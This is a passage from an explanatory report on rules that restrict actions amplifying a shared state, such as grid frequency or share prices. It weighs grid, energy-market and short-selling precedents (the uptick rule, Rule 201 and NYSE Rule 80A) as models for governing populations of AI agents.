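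FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a joint study by network operators and the solar industry, estimated that 315,000 systems needed work, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Under its projections, about a third of the capacity would get gradual reduction and the rest would get staggered cut-offs. Technicians had to visit most sites because few smaller systems allowed remote maintenance.

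The ordinance set a final deadline of December 2014. In August 2014, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations* reported that the work had run late because it involved so many network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. In ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014), the grid operators expected the German and Italian retrofits to finish by the end of 2015, or possibly a year later. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to steady the frequency on some occasions.

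BMWi describes a second problem, at 49.5 Hz. If the frequency fell that low, wind farms and other small power plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off automatically. That would deepen the shortage, so switching off is an amplifying action here, and a direction-restricted rule would bar it. The government had to order new settings for about 21,000 plants to deal with this problem as well. The same rule would not have prevented the 50.2 Hz problem, because it would have allowed all 9 GW of solar power to switch off at once.

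### Limiting the size and timing of corrections

A rule for AI agents could copy the German approach and require a *graded response*, in which each agent makes a smaller correction. If each of the 500 agents corrects 0.0025 of the deviation instead of 0.005, the multiplier changes from −1.5 to −0.25. The deviation then goes from −6 to +1.5 to about −0.4 and soon disappears. But the safe amount depends on the number of agents. At 0.0025 each, the swings grow again with more than 800 agents. A platform that counts its active agents could lower the limit on each agent's correction as others join. For the Belgian batteries, Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the grid operator could prescribe how the batteries respond, or fine those that contribute to a large overshoot.

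A *random delay* spreads the corrections over time. If about 100 of the 500 agents act in each step, the deviation halves each time, as it does with a population of 100. This works only if agents check the price again just before acting. If the agents decide on their purchases at the start and only delay making them, they still buy enough to raise the price by 15.

Giving every agent the same delay can make things worse, because they still act together, but on older information. According to a blog post by Spectral, an energy technology company, TenneT tried publishing its balancing data after five minutes instead of two. Periods in which the grid needed correction in both directions were just as common as before, and TenneT reversed the change. This is weak evidence, since many new companies were entering the market at the time and TenneT had joined a European balancing platform.

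A *size cap* limits how much each agent can do at once. If no agent may move the price by more than 0.01 per step, the 500 agents can together move it by at most 5 per step. The deviation then goes −6, −1, +1.5, −2.25, +2.75, and alternates between −2.25 and +2.75 forever after that. The cap keeps the swings small but doesn't end them, because it has no effect on the small corrections that start the next swing.

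Another option is to stop rewarding corrections once there have been enough. Doucet (2023) describes how the Dutch system switches from a single imbalance price to separate prices for surpluses and shortages, to limit companies' corrections before they reverse the imbalance. A reversal is expensive because some reserves are still winding down while the opposite ones are starting up.

### Hard cases

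Whether closing a position counts as dampening depends on which way the market is moving. A short seller closes by buying, which dampens a falling market, so the rule allows it. The same purchase amplifies a rising market, so a rule that also covered rises would trap the seller in a growing loss. An owner who wants to sell a falling share faces the same problem, because the sale amplifies the fall.

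Exempting everyone who is closing a position could leave too few sellers covered, because much panic selling is by people selling what they own. If 800 of the 1,000 sellers in the earlier example own their shares, the exemption leaves only 20% of them covered, which is below the 23% needed to stop the fall from reinforcing itself.

Index arbitrage pairs a trade in index futures with an opposite trade in the shares. If the future has fallen further than the shares, the arbitrageur buys the future, which dampens the fall in the futures market, and sells the shares, which amplifies the fall in the stock market. If a rule bars the sale, the arbitrageur will probably not buy the future either, because the purchase would no longer be hedged against a further fall. The rule would then protect shares by removing a buyer from the futures market, where the selling may be heavier. Whether that trade-off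 is worthwhile depends on conditions in both markets, which a stock exchange can't judge from its own orders alone.

A single action can create a similar conflict. A home battery that charges during a national surplus of power helps balance the country's grid but adds to the load on its own street. *Enabling Aggregators to Deploy Battery Capacity for Congestion Management* (2025) reports that Dutch local grid companies fear that many batteries responding to national prices together will overload transformers and cables. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) proposes imbalance prices that also depend on local congestion. A direction-restricted rule would likewise need a measure of each shared state and a decision about which takes priority when they conflict.

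Agents can raise the gain by doing nothing, as buyers did when they withdrew from the market in May 2010. A direction-restricted rule would have allowed their withdrawal because it was not a trade and had no direction.

Grid operators pay for dampening actions in advance to make sure enough helpers are available. BMWi describes a German scheme, in force from 2013, in which grid operators sought 3,000 MW a month from large electricity users willing to cut their consumption on request. Half had to be available within seconds and half within 15 minutes. These users received a monthly payment for being ready, and more if they had to cut back. An exchange or a computing platform could make similar agreements with some of its agents.

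*Switching to the cheapest supplier.* Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example from markets such as energy and insurance, where a few companies sell much the same service. Many households use AI agents to find the best deal. When one supplier lowers its price slightly, a huge number of agents switch to it. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. The cycle repeats, with agents switching rapidly from one supplier to another.

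It is unclear what a direction-restricted rule should bar here. Suppose three suppliers have 100,000 of these customers each, and all the agents choose the one that has lowered its price. If the aggregate state is that supplier's number of customers, every switch is amplifying. A rule with a limit of 150,000 customers would turn away 150,000 of the 200,000 households trying to switch, and protect the more expensive suppliers from competition. If the aggregate state is the difference between the suppliers' prices, switching is dampening, because it leads the cheapest supplier to raise its price. The rule would then allow all 200,000 switches.

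The number of customers also has no obvious reference level, since a cheaper supplier should gain some. The compulsory delays and pauses that Reid and colleagues propose avoid this problem because they apply regardless of direction. The delays would work better if they varied at random and the agents checked prices again before switching.

### Which shared states have a clear direction

Direction is well defined when there is a single measured quantity, an agreed reference level that news does not change, and a known effect for each action. The examples meet these conditions to different degrees.

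| Aggregate state | Reference level | Is direction clear? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency | 50 Hz | yes | too many corrections at once |
| National power balance | zero surplus or shortage | yes | late data and overloaded local cables |
| Load on a local cable | its safe capacity | yes, when the load is too high | conflict with the national balance |
| Length of a server queue | what the server can handle promptly | yes, when the queue is too long | many programs resending requests together |
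| Price of a share | a recent price | only relative to that price | real news can change the share's worth |
| One supplier's number of customers | none agreed | no | growth may be the result of a better offer |

The physical quantities and the queue have the clearest direction because their limits come from equipment. A new request always lengthens a server's queue, and a change in public opinion or company profits does not affect how many requests the server can handle. A rule for these systems could use a fairly low threshold if it also limited how many agents could correct a deviation at once.

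A platform can reliably identify which orders push a price away from a recent level, but not which orders make it less accurate. The rule is easiest to defend for falls that are too large and sudden for any plausible news to explain. When shares of large companies traded for a penny in 2010, it was clear, even without an exact estimate of their worth, that further sales were pushing prices in the wrong direction. After a fall of only 3%, there is much less reason to assume that the sellers are wrong.

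## Tick tests on short selling: the uptick rule and Rule 201

From 1938 to 2007, American regulations restricted short sellers whenever a stock's latest move was downward, even by a single tick. A newer rule, which markets have had to follow since 2011, restricts them only after a fall of 10%. The two rules provide the most direct evidence on the second premise, that restricting one class of actions calms the whole system. The SEC tested the older rule in an experiment on about a thousand stocks, and the newer rule lets researchers compare nearly identical stocks that fell by slightly more or slightly less than 10%.

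### The uptick rule, trade by trade

According to *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), a study by SEC economists, the agency examined two weeks of trading in 20 stocks after sharp price falls in the autumn of 1937 and found that short sales made up a significant part of the trading. In January 1938 the SEC adopted the older of the two rules, Rule 10a-1, known as the "uptick rule".

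From 1939 the rule allowed a short sale at any price above the last trade's price. It also allowed one at the same price as the last trade if that price was higher than the most recent different price. The table shows a few consecutive trades, starting just after the price rose from $20.02.

| Trade | Price | Latest change in price | Lowest legal price for a short sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.03 | up | $20.03 |
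| 2 | $20.03 | up | $20.03 |
| 3 | $20.02 | down | $20.03 |
| 4 | $20.02 | down | $20.03 |
| 5 | $20.01 | down | $20.02 |
| 6 | $20.02 | up | $20.02 |

After trade 3, a short seller could not accept a bid of $20.02. The seller had to offer the shares at $20.03 and wait for a buyer. After trade 6, a short sale at $20.02 was legal again, although the price was still lower than at the start. The rule therefore stopped short sellers from setting new lows, but it did not keep them out of a falling market, because even a steep fall usually includes small upticks. In 1963 the SEC concluded that the rule was inadequate, after finding heavy short selling in some leading stocks before and during the market break of May 1962.

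In terms of the general definition, the reference level was the most recent different price, the threshold was one tick, and the release condition was the next uptick. The rule applied at all times, so it hindered short sellers even in rising stocks. Studies reviewed by the SEC's economists found that short sellers of rising stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) could sell at the best bid less than 15% of the time.

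According to Diether, Lee and Werner's *It's SHO Time!* (2007), the NYSE's software converted short-sale orders that would have broken the rule into offers at a price the rule allowed. Suppose the last trade was an uptick to $28.05 and the best bid was $28.00. If a short seller asked to sell immediately, the software turned the request into an offer at $28.05, which added to the shares on offer instead of using up a waiting bid.

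### Smaller ticks and other venues

The uptick rule became easier to satisfy as ticks shrank. Until 1997 the usual tick was an eighth of a dollar, so a short seller who could not sell at $20.00 had to find a buyer at $20.125. The tick fell to a sixteenth of a dollar that year and to one cent in 2001, after which the same seller needed a buyer at only $20.01. Research reviewed by the SEC found that short sales went through faster and at better prices after the 1997 change alone.

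Competition between trading venues weakened the "bid test", a milder restriction that applied to Nasdaq-listed stocks from 1994. The test restricted short sales only when the best bid had fallen, and it exempted market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. Two electronic venues, Archipelago and INET, didn't enforce it. Diether and colleagues report that these venues handled 43% of trading in Nasdaq stocks in May 2005.

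Some short sellers were evidently using other venues to avoid the test. When the SEC suspended it for a group of stocks, Nasdaq's share of short selling in those stocks rose by 2.6 percentage points more than in stocks still subject to it. This is *displacement*, the movement of barred activity to places a rule does not cover. The uptick rule was harder to avoid this way because it also applied to NYSE stocks on other venues. Archipelago adjusted short orders in those stocks to a legal price, and INET rejected orders that would have broken the rule.

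### An experiment on a thousand stocks

By 2004 the SEC wanted to know whether these restrictions still served a purpose. It sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large American companies, by home market and then by trading volume. It picked every third stock, starting with the second, and suspended the price tests for those stocks from 2 May 2005. *Unshackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2008) puts the number of these stocks at about 1,000. The rest of the index was the comparison group.

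*The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2024) calls this a randomized trial. The SEC actually assigned stocks to groups by a fixed pattern, but a stock's place in the pattern had nothing to do with how it would react to short selling. The groups were also very similar beforehand, with short sales making up 24.4% of trading in the exchange-listed stocks about to be freed from the tick tests and 24.3% in the comparison group.

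The table shows what changed in stocks freed from the uptick rule, the stronger of the two tests. Where a study measured the difference from the comparison group, the table gives that difference.

| Measure | After the test was lifted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short sales as a share of all trading | up 2 percentage points | SEC |
| Shares sold short and not yet bought back | no clear change | SEC |
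| Share of trades on a downtick | from 46% to almost 50% | SEC |
| Shares on offer at the best price | down about 28% | Diether and colleagues |
| Spread (gap between best bid and best offer) | up 0.19 cents | Diether and colleagues |
| Volatility over five minutes | slightly higher | both |
| Volatility over a day | no clear change on average | both |

Most of these changes follow directly from how the rule worked. Once short sellers no longer had to wait above the bid, fewer shares were on offer and more trades happened on downticks. The extra short-term volatility affected rises as much as falls, and Diether and colleagues could not detect it over 30-minute periods. They concluded that the SEC could safely remove the tests permanently.

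The SEC's economists found that without the test, daily volatility rose for small companies' stocks and fell for large companies' stocks, a difference that the average doesn't show. Small companies' stocks usually have fewer waiting bids, which may explain why they became more volatile.

The economists also looked for signs of "bear raids", in which short sellers drive a price down and profit before it recovers. If the rule had been preventing such raids, the freed stocks should have shown more sudden falls followed by quick recoveries. They did, with 338 large falls per 100,000 five-minute periods that reversed in the next period, compared with 281 in the comparison group. But large rises that reversed were also more common, at 339 compared with 281, and raids would not explain those. Over 30-minute periods the difference disappeared.

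### What happened after bad news

Because most trading days are uneventful, a rule meant for falling markets could help on bad days even if it shows no effect on average. *The Uptick Rule of Short Sale Regulation* (Bai, 2008) therefore examines only companies that had just reported lower profits than analysts expected, between May and November 2005. Prices of stocks under the rule fell as far and as fast as those of exempt stocks, and the two groups had similar levels of short selling during the day. On the NYSE, short sellers whose orders the rule had blocked found buyers within 15 minutes.

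A poor earnings report is real news, so the lack of price support does not by itself show that the rule failed. The delay of less than 15 minutes matters more, because there is little reason to think the rule would have held back short sellers much longer in a panic with a similar number of buyers.

The SEC's economists describe an earlier study by Ferri, Christophe and Angel of Nasdaq stocks between September 2000 and August 2001, when prices were falling quickly. The study compared stocks under the bid test with similar stocks of smaller companies that were not under it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the amount of short selling or in the number of days that combined unusually heavy short selling with unusually poor returns.

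In June 2007 the SEC voted to abolish the uptick rule and forbid exchanges from imposing their own tests, effective 6 July. The agency's economists had warned that traders might behave differently after a permanent repeal, and that manipulators might have held back while researchers were watching.

The experiment had two other weaknesses as evidence about runaway falls. It took place in a calm market, and it could miss effects that spread between stocks. If heavier selling in the freed stocks also frightened owners of the others, both groups would fall together and comparing them would show little difference.

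### The case for bringing the rule back

A financial crisis began within months of the repeal. On 22 February 2010, two days before the SEC voted on a replacement, researchers from the New England Complex Systems Institute presented a dissent to SEC staff. In *Regulation of Short Selling*, Bar-Yam, Harmon and colleagues (2010) argued that the pilot had contained evidence predicting a crash.

Bar-Yam and colleagues first noted that, over six months, NYSE stocks exempt from the tick test gained 9.2%, while those still subject to it gained 11.6%. The SEC's economists had found that this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Bar-Yam and colleagues showed that it was significant if they pooled NYSE and Nasdaq stocks, removed a few extreme cases or made certain other changes to the analysis. They calculated a 75% probability that repeal would eliminate more than half of the market's usual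 gains.

That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. A result so close to the threshold can easily cross it when researchers try several methods, and the SEC's economists found no difference in returns after adjusting for risk. Even if the gap was real, it could have been a one-time correction. Restrictions on short selling can keep a stock overpriced by making it harder for pessimists to act on their views. Removing them would then lower the price once, without reducing its growth in every later six-month period.

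The dissenters also counted NYSE stocks that lost more than 40% in a day. There were 14 in the year from the end of March 2000 and 32 in the year from the end of September 2007, after the repeal. They chose these years because the market had behaved similarly in both. But the later year included a banking crisis that damaged many companies, and no American stocks were still under the rule for comparison. The SEC noted that prices also fell steeply in countries that had kept such restrictions.

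Their point about sudden reversals is stronger. The SEC's economists had played down the increase in reversals because it was the same in both directions, which was evidence against bear raids. Bar-Yam and colleagues replied that more frequent jumps in either direction could make a market less stable. This would matter for a population of agents that react to every price move, even if nobody was manipulating the price. The pilot offers only weak support for the concern, since the extra reversals appeared over five minutes but not over thirty.

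They also objected to any version of the rule with a threshold. Using the actual orders for shares in the bank Lehman Brothers on the morning of 10 July 2008, they calculated the effect of a very large short sale. The old uptick rule would have prevented it from pushing the price below that of the last trade, but a rule with a 10% threshold would have let it use up one bid after another until the price was down 10%. This is a real drawback of leaving agents unrestricted until a threshold is reached. The alternative is to restrict them every day, including when prices are rising.

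### Rule 201

In 2009 the SEC asked for comments on permanent tests and on restrictions triggered by a large price fall. It chose a triggered restriction, adopting Rule 201 in February 2010 by three votes to two, and trading venues had to comply from 28 February 2011. The agency estimated that compliance would cost the industry $1 billion to set up and another $1 billion a year.

Suppose a stock closes at $50 on Monday. If it falls to $45 on Tuesday morning, Rule 201 applies for the rest of Tuesday and all of Wednesday. If the best bid is $44.90, a short seller on an exchange has to ask for at least $44.91, unless the order is exempt. This holds even after an uptick, whereas the old uptick rule would have let a short seller accept the $44.90 bid if the last trade had been an uptick to that price.

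Short sellers can therefore still trade, but they can't be sure when. In *Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?*, Barardehi, Bird and colleagues (2023) measured how long stocks took to tick up again after a downtick. The median was 58 seconds and the average nearly four minutes. This delay is a minor inconvenience for a person, but a trading program that tries to profit from the next few seconds may lose its opportunity.

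If the stock falls another 10% from its latest close while the restriction is on, the restriction starts again. This is rare. About 95% of the restrictions that Barardehi and colleagues counted ended on the day after they began.

### Stocks on either side of the threshold

Barardehi and colleagues, in a study later published in *Management Science*, compared stocks that had fallen 10% with stocks that had nearly fallen that far. A comparison with the rest of the market would be misleading, because stocks that have fallen 10% differ from other stocks in many ways and often rebound on their own.

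They divided each trading day into six periods of 65 minutes. If one stock fell 10.1% and another fell 9.9% in the same period of the same day, the rule applied only to the first, though the two differed little otherwise. The researchers tracked both until the end of the next day. Their main comparison covered stocks that were down between 8% and 12% at their lowest point, from March 2011 to March 2013, and adjusted for how far each had fallen. This gave nearly 26,000 observations, including 5,296 separate restrictions on 1,891 stocks.

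Short-sale volume was about 8% lower in the restricted stocks, although the data covered only off-exchange trades. The share of trading that sellers initiated, by accepting a bid instead of waiting for a buyer, fell by about 5%. Sellers offered 11% more shares at the best price, while the number of shares that buyers were bidding for did not clearly change. Spreads narrowed and volatility fell.

Restricted stocks also returned 0.058 percentage points more per 65-minute period, or about 0.35 percentage points more a day. A typical restriction lasted a little over a day and a half, so the total gain was close to 0.6%, or about 26 cents on a $45 share.

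Several checks support the view that the rule caused the difference. The researchers repeated the comparison at false thresholds of 5%, 6%, 14% and 15%, where Rule 201 changes nothing, and found no similar gain. They also created 1,000 artificial data sets in which the rule had no effect, and none produced a gain as large as the real one. Stocks did not bunch on either side of the 10% threshold, which they might have done if traders were pushing prices across it or holding them back.

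The gain did not visibly reverse after the restriction ended. Barardehi and colleagues infer from this that the rule prevented temporary selling pressure, because short sellers who had only postponed their sales would have pushed the price down later. The evidence that the gain lasted is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Their estimates for the next nine trading days add up to a loss of about 0.1%, give or take roughly 0.6 percentage points if the daily errors are independent, so stocks could have kept the whole gain or lost nearly all of it.

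### Evidence against the rule

In the first study of Rule 201, *Short-Selling*, Jain, Jain and McInish (2010) reached the opposite conclusion, that the rule had no benefits and stocks recovered better without it. But their data ended in October 2010, four months before trading venues had to comply. They also counted the Flash Crash as a failure of the rule, although it happened four days before the rule's legal effective date. Their before-and-after comparison therefore provides little evidence of the rule's effects when exchanges enforce it.

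Two of their other findings don't depend on those dates. Even before the SEC approved the rule, short sales' share of trading was 2.4 percentage points lower on the day a stock fell 10% than on the day before. Short sellers were not, on average, rushing into these falls. In a simulation of short sales during the 2008 crisis, up to 83% of orders that complied with Rule 201 would have found a buyer within five minutes, so the rule would have delayed most short sellers only briefly.

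Later research is mixed. Barardehi and colleagues cite a 2015 thesis by Halmrast that found little sign of recovery in the minutes after a restriction began, and work by Florindo and others that found somewhat higher returns the next day. Nobody has repeated the threshold comparison in a crash as large as 2008's. The two years the comparison covers also came before the permanent price bands of April 2013, which now limit the same falls by other means. Rule 201 was still in force when the study appeared in October 2023.

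The old uptick rule may also have made the October 1987 crash worse. According to Jain and colleagues, a 1989 paper by Macey, Mitchell and Netter argued that the rule hampered index arbitrage that month and separated share prices from futures prices. An arbitrageur who can't sell shares short has less reason to buy the cheaper future.

*Total bans on short selling* have a worse record than tick tests. In September 2008, days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the SEC banned short selling in 797 financial stocks, and many other countries imposed their own bans. Studies reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that the American ban widened spreads and increased volatility within the day. Bans elsewhere also made trading harder, especially in small companies, and did not support prices. American bank shares rose, but the government announced a bank rescue at about the same time. A ban removes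 the short sellers who wait above the bid as well as those who push the price down, which leaves buyers with fewer people to trade with. By contrast, the number of shares on offer went up under Rule 201.

### Did Rule 201 stop any runaway falls?

Rule 201 appears to have reduced selling and raised prices a little, which supports the premise that restricting one class of actions can calm a market. These effects do not show that the rule stopped falls that would otherwise have sustained themselves. In the gain model, a fall ends on its own if the gain is below one, and even then a rule that lowers the gain makes it end slightly sooner.

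Suppose a stock has just dropped by 1% and the gain is 0.7. The moves that follow add up to a further 2.33% fall. If a rule with 5% coverage lowers the gain to 0.665, the further fall is 1.99%. The stock ends about 0.35% higher, close to the daily effect that Barardehi and colleagues measured, even though the fall would have died out without the rule.

The same average could also come from a large effect on a few stocks. If the rule saved one stock in a hundred from a further 35% loss and did nothing for the other 99, the average gain would again be 0.35%. The average alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a comparison with unrestricted stocks helps. Among stocks within one percentage point of the threshold, those just short of it gained about 0.20% per 65-minute period afterwards, while those under the rule gained 0.25%. Stocks therefore recovered about four-fifths as much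 without the rule, and the typical stock in the study was not in a runaway fall.

The study is also least informative about the sharpest falls. A stock that went from 9% down to 20% down within a single 65-minute period is not in the main comparison, because its lowest point was outside the range of 8% to 12%. The results for days when the whole market did badly are also unclear. Leaving out the worst tenth of market days raised the estimated effect by about half, which suggests that the rule helped less on those days. But leaving out only 8 August 2011, when an exceptional number of stocks triggered the rule, slightly lowered the estimate.

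The main reason to doubt that either rule could have stopped a strong runaway fall is that each prevented only a small share of selling. Lifting the uptick rule raised short selling from about 24% to 26% of all trading, so the rule had been preventing only about 2% of all sales. It had a larger effect on more forceful selling, where the seller initiates the trade. Based on figures from Diether and colleagues, sellers initiated about 45% of trading in the NYSE stocks freed from the rule before the change and 49% after it, so the rule had been preventing roughly 8% of such selling. For Rule 201 the corresponding figure is about 5%.

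If those percentages are a fair guide to coverage, the uptick rule could end a self-reinforcing fall only when the gain was below about 1.09, and Rule 201 only when it was below about 1.05. Neither rule comes close to the 23% coverage needed at a gain of 1.3. Both rules left owners free to sell, and owners account for most selling. A platform for AI agents could restrict every order that pushes the price further down, whether or not the agent owns the shares. That would give much higher coverage, but it would also trap owners with good reasons to sell, and the research on short selling can't show how they would react.

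## NYSE Rule 80A: a tick test for computer-driven arbitrage

Rule 80A of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is the closest stock-market precedent for a direction-restricted rule for AI agents. The tick tests on short selling applied to anyone who sold borrowed shares, whether a person or a program placed the order. Rule 80A applied only to index arbitrage, a strategy that firms ran by computer, and only on days when the whole market had moved a long way. From the summer of 1990, once the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen 50 points from the previous day's close, arbitrageurs could sell shares only on upticks. Once it had risen 50 points, they could buy only on downticks.

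### Why regulators suspected index arbitrage

Index arbitrage can carry a fall in the futures market into the stock market, as it did in the Flash Crash. In October 1987, some of the selling in futures came from *portfolio insurance*, a strategy with built-in positive feedback in which a fund sells index futures whenever its shares lose value.

A staff member of the presidential task force on the 1987 crash describes one round of this feedback in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (stories.finance). On the Wednesday before the crash, the Dow fell 44 points in half an hour. Portfolio insurers responded by selling futures equivalent to $530 million of stock, and arbitrageurs passed the resulting fall in futures back to the stock market. The following Monday, 19 October, the Dow lost 508 points, or 22.6%. The task force concluded that index arbitrage had transmitted selling pressure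 from the futures market to the stock market, according to *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets* (Goldstein, 2015).

The CFTC (1988), the futures regulator, disputed this account, which it called the "cascade theory". It argued that the theory described, at most, a brief realignment of two prices after investors had decided that shares were worth less. The regulator's preliminary figures, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*, linked only about 9% of the stock sold on the NYSE that Monday to index arbitrage, a smaller share than usual.

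A committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which had its own futures business to defend, argued in its *Final Report* (1988) that futures only seemed to fall first. Many stocks opened late that morning, so the published index still included Friday's prices when futures prices already reflected Monday's news. The committee also calculated that futures traders had absorbed selling equivalent to 85 million shares, about 14% of the day's NYSE volume, without passing it on to New York. Everyone in the dispute accepted that arbitrage moved some selling from one market to the other, but they disagreed about whether it made the total fall larger.

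Prices plunged again on 13 October 1989. The SEC found that index arbitrage and other *program trading*, the buying or selling of a whole basket of stocks at once, had significantly accelerated the decline, according to WatersTechnology's *Core Dump*. WatersTechnology's *SEC And CFTC Reports Clash Over October's Black Friday* reported that the CFTC disagreed after looking at essentially the same data. Public anger at program trading led the NYSE to propose a tick test for arbitrage in February 1990. Most of the letters to the SEC about it were hostile, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, but the agency approved the rule on 30 July.

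### How the rule worked

An earlier version of the rule, introduced in April 1988, barred arbitrageurs from the exchange's automated order system whenever the Dow had moved 50 points, even if their orders would have pushed prices back. The 1990 version instead restricted orders by their direction, and it applied however they reached the exchange.

If the Dow closed yesterday at 2,900 and falls to 2,850 today, every arbitrage order to sell a stock in the S&P 500 index must be marked "sell plus", which subjects it to the same test as a short sale under the old uptick rule. Arbitrageurs may still buy shares at any price. If the Dow instead rises to 2,950, arbitrage purchases must be marked "buy minus", which applies the same test in reverse, and arbitrageurs may sell at any price.

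The restriction ended when the Dow came back within 25 points of the previous close (2,875 in this example) or at the end of the trading day. The gap between the trigger and release levels kept the restriction from switching on and off rapidly, although it could still apply more than once in a day. The exchange exempted certain orders to trade at the closing price on days when index options and futures expired.

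The rule made arbitrage risky without forbidding it. If the future costs 310 and the shares cost 312, an arbitrageur who trades both at once locks in a profit of 2. Under the rule, the arbitrageur could buy the future immediately but had to wait for an uptick in each stock before selling it. If the shares fell to an average of 309 in the meantime, the profit became a loss of 1.

The first test came within days, on 3 August, when, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Dow dropped 50 points in the first 23 minutes of trading, according to WatersTechnology's *IRAQ's Hussein Allows NYSE To Test New Circuit Breaker*.

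### What happened after 39 triggers

*Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997) is the most detailed study of the rule, which took effect 68 times between August 1990 and December 1993. Overdahl and McMillan examined the 39 cases that fell in the middle of the trading day, leaving out days when the CME's own limits on futures trading also applied. Their controls were 27 days from the years before the rule, when the Dow had also moved 50 points but arbitrageurs could trade freely. They left out 1988 because the earlier rule applied then.

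The table gives their averages before and after the 50-point move. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%.

| Measure | Falling days, rule on | Falling control days | Rising days, rule on | Rising control days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage in the restricted direction over 90 minutes, $ million | 124 → 45 | 100 → 130 | 162 → 44 | 133 → 127 |
| Volatility of the stock index, minute by minute, basis points | 3.55 → 2.34 | 3.05 → 3.90 | 2.14 → 1.84 | 2.71 → 2.81 |
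| Volatility of the future, minute by minute, basis points | 6.48 → 7.64 | 7.44 → 7.99 | 4.30 → 4.63 | 8.04 → 6.98 |
| Average spread, basis points | 96.3 → 100.3 | 82.4 → 87.7 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 74.0 → 75.7 |
| Speed at which stocks close a price gap with the future | 0.157 → 0.070 | 0.115 → 0.103 | 0.104 → 0.077 | 0.103 → 0.105 |

The rule clearly restrained the traders it was aimed at. On the control days, arbitrage selling grew by about 30% after the Dow had fallen 50 points. At that rate, selling on days under the rule would have grown from $124 million to about $161 million. It was actually $45 million, or 28% of that amount. The same calculation for rising days also gives 28%.

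Arbitrage for customers almost disappeared, falling to less than 7% of the expected volume. Firms trading for themselves cut back by more than half, but their remaining volume was not significantly below the volume on control days. Overdahl and McMillan suggest that some large firms were already placing orders that waited for upticks. These firms had many trading desks and could not easily tell whether a given sale counted as short, so waiting for an uptick was a simple way to avoid breaking the uptick rule.

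Stock and futures prices did not drift apart despite the loss of most arbitrage. The last row of the table gives the estimated share of a gap between the two prices that the stock index closes each minute. Averaged over all 39 cases, this share fell from 0.131 to 0.073 once the rule was on, while on the control days it hardly changed, from 0.109 to 0.104. Ignoring the other terms in the equation, half of a gap would take about five minutes to close before the trigger and about nine minutes after it.

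Overdahl and McMillan offer two explanations for why the gaps still closed. Market makers in New York could see the price of the future and lower their own bids without waiting for an arbitrageur to sell to them. Investors who had planned to buy shares during a fall could also buy the cheaper future instead, which supported the future's price and reduced demand for shares. Rule 80A could not prevent either response because neither involved selling shares.

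Stock volatility was about 50% lower on falling days and nearly 20% lower on rising days than on the control days. Futures volatility was slightly higher on the days under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spreads barely differed, although the researchers had usable spread data for only 20 of the 39 cases. Trading of all kinds in the S&P 500 stocks was also lower than on the control days, by nearly 30% on falling days and 7% on rising days.

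### Why lower volatility need not mean a calmer market

Volatility measured minute by minute falls when prices take longer to reach the same level, so a 50% drop in volatility is not by itself strong evidence for the rule. Suppose bad news should lower an index by 8 points. The index falls that far in one minute in a fast market and in four minutes in a slow one.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Total | Typical one-minute move |
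|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 4 |
| Slow market | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −8 | 2 |

The typical move here is the square root of the average squared move, a standard measure of volatility. It is half as large in the slow market, although investors have lost just as much. Each move in the slow market also helps to predict the next one, which is called *positive autocorrelation*.

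Overdahl and McMillan found this pattern in their data. Each minute's return was related to the previous minute's return before the trigger, and to the returns of the previous two minutes under the rule. This fits with price gaps closing more slowly, because arbitrageurs sell hundreds of stocks at once, and without them the stocks catch up with the future one by one. The drop in trading may have added to the effect, since the published index uses each stock's last trade, so it contains older prices when trading is thin. The study does not establish how much of the 50% comes from this smoothing.

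The path of the index is more informative, because smoothing does not change where a fall ends. In the half hour after the 50-point move, the index followed much the same path with and without the rule, going a little further in the same direction and then levelling off. If Rule 80A had stopped falls that would otherwise have continued, the index should have kept falling on the control days.

In the gain model, the gain on a typical 50-point day was already below one, so the 39 cases can't show what the rule would have done in a runaway fall. Such a fall was more likely on days when futures hit their own limits, but the sample doesn't include those days. Overdahl and McMillan did not test the common claim that Rule 80A had prevented crashes, because they saw no way to state it as a hypothesis that data could refute.

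Overall, they concluded that the rule had little impact. They did not attribute the changes they saw to it, because similar changes had followed large moves before 1990. That caution is reasonable for the spreads and the path of the index, but harder to justify for arbitrage selling and stock volatility on falling days, which decreased under the rule and increased on the control days.

### Where other studies disagree

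The NYSE's own review in 1991 was more favourable. The exchange concluded that the rule had dampened volatility, according to a staff report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The rule seemed to curb the momentum of falls but not of rises. The exchange found no magnet effect, although short-term volatility increased as the Dow approached the trigger.

Santoni and Liu (1993), in *Circuit breakers and stock market volatility*, studied the first months of the rule, and later readers drew different lessons from their results. Overdahl and McMillan cite their finding that one-minute volatility fell after the trigger, whereas it rose after similar moves in the control period. The Working Group's staff cite their finding that volatility on 50-point days was higher overall after the exchange adopted the rule. Both findings can be true because the first compares the hours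 before and after a trigger, while the second compares days from different periods. The rule's first months also coincided with the Gulf crisis, which could have made those days more volatile for reasons unrelated to arbitrage.

Santoni and Liu also questioned the aim of reducing "excess volatility". The idea implies that investors sometimes push prices to levels that calmer people know are wrong, and an exchange could know its rule was helping only if it could recognise when this was happening.

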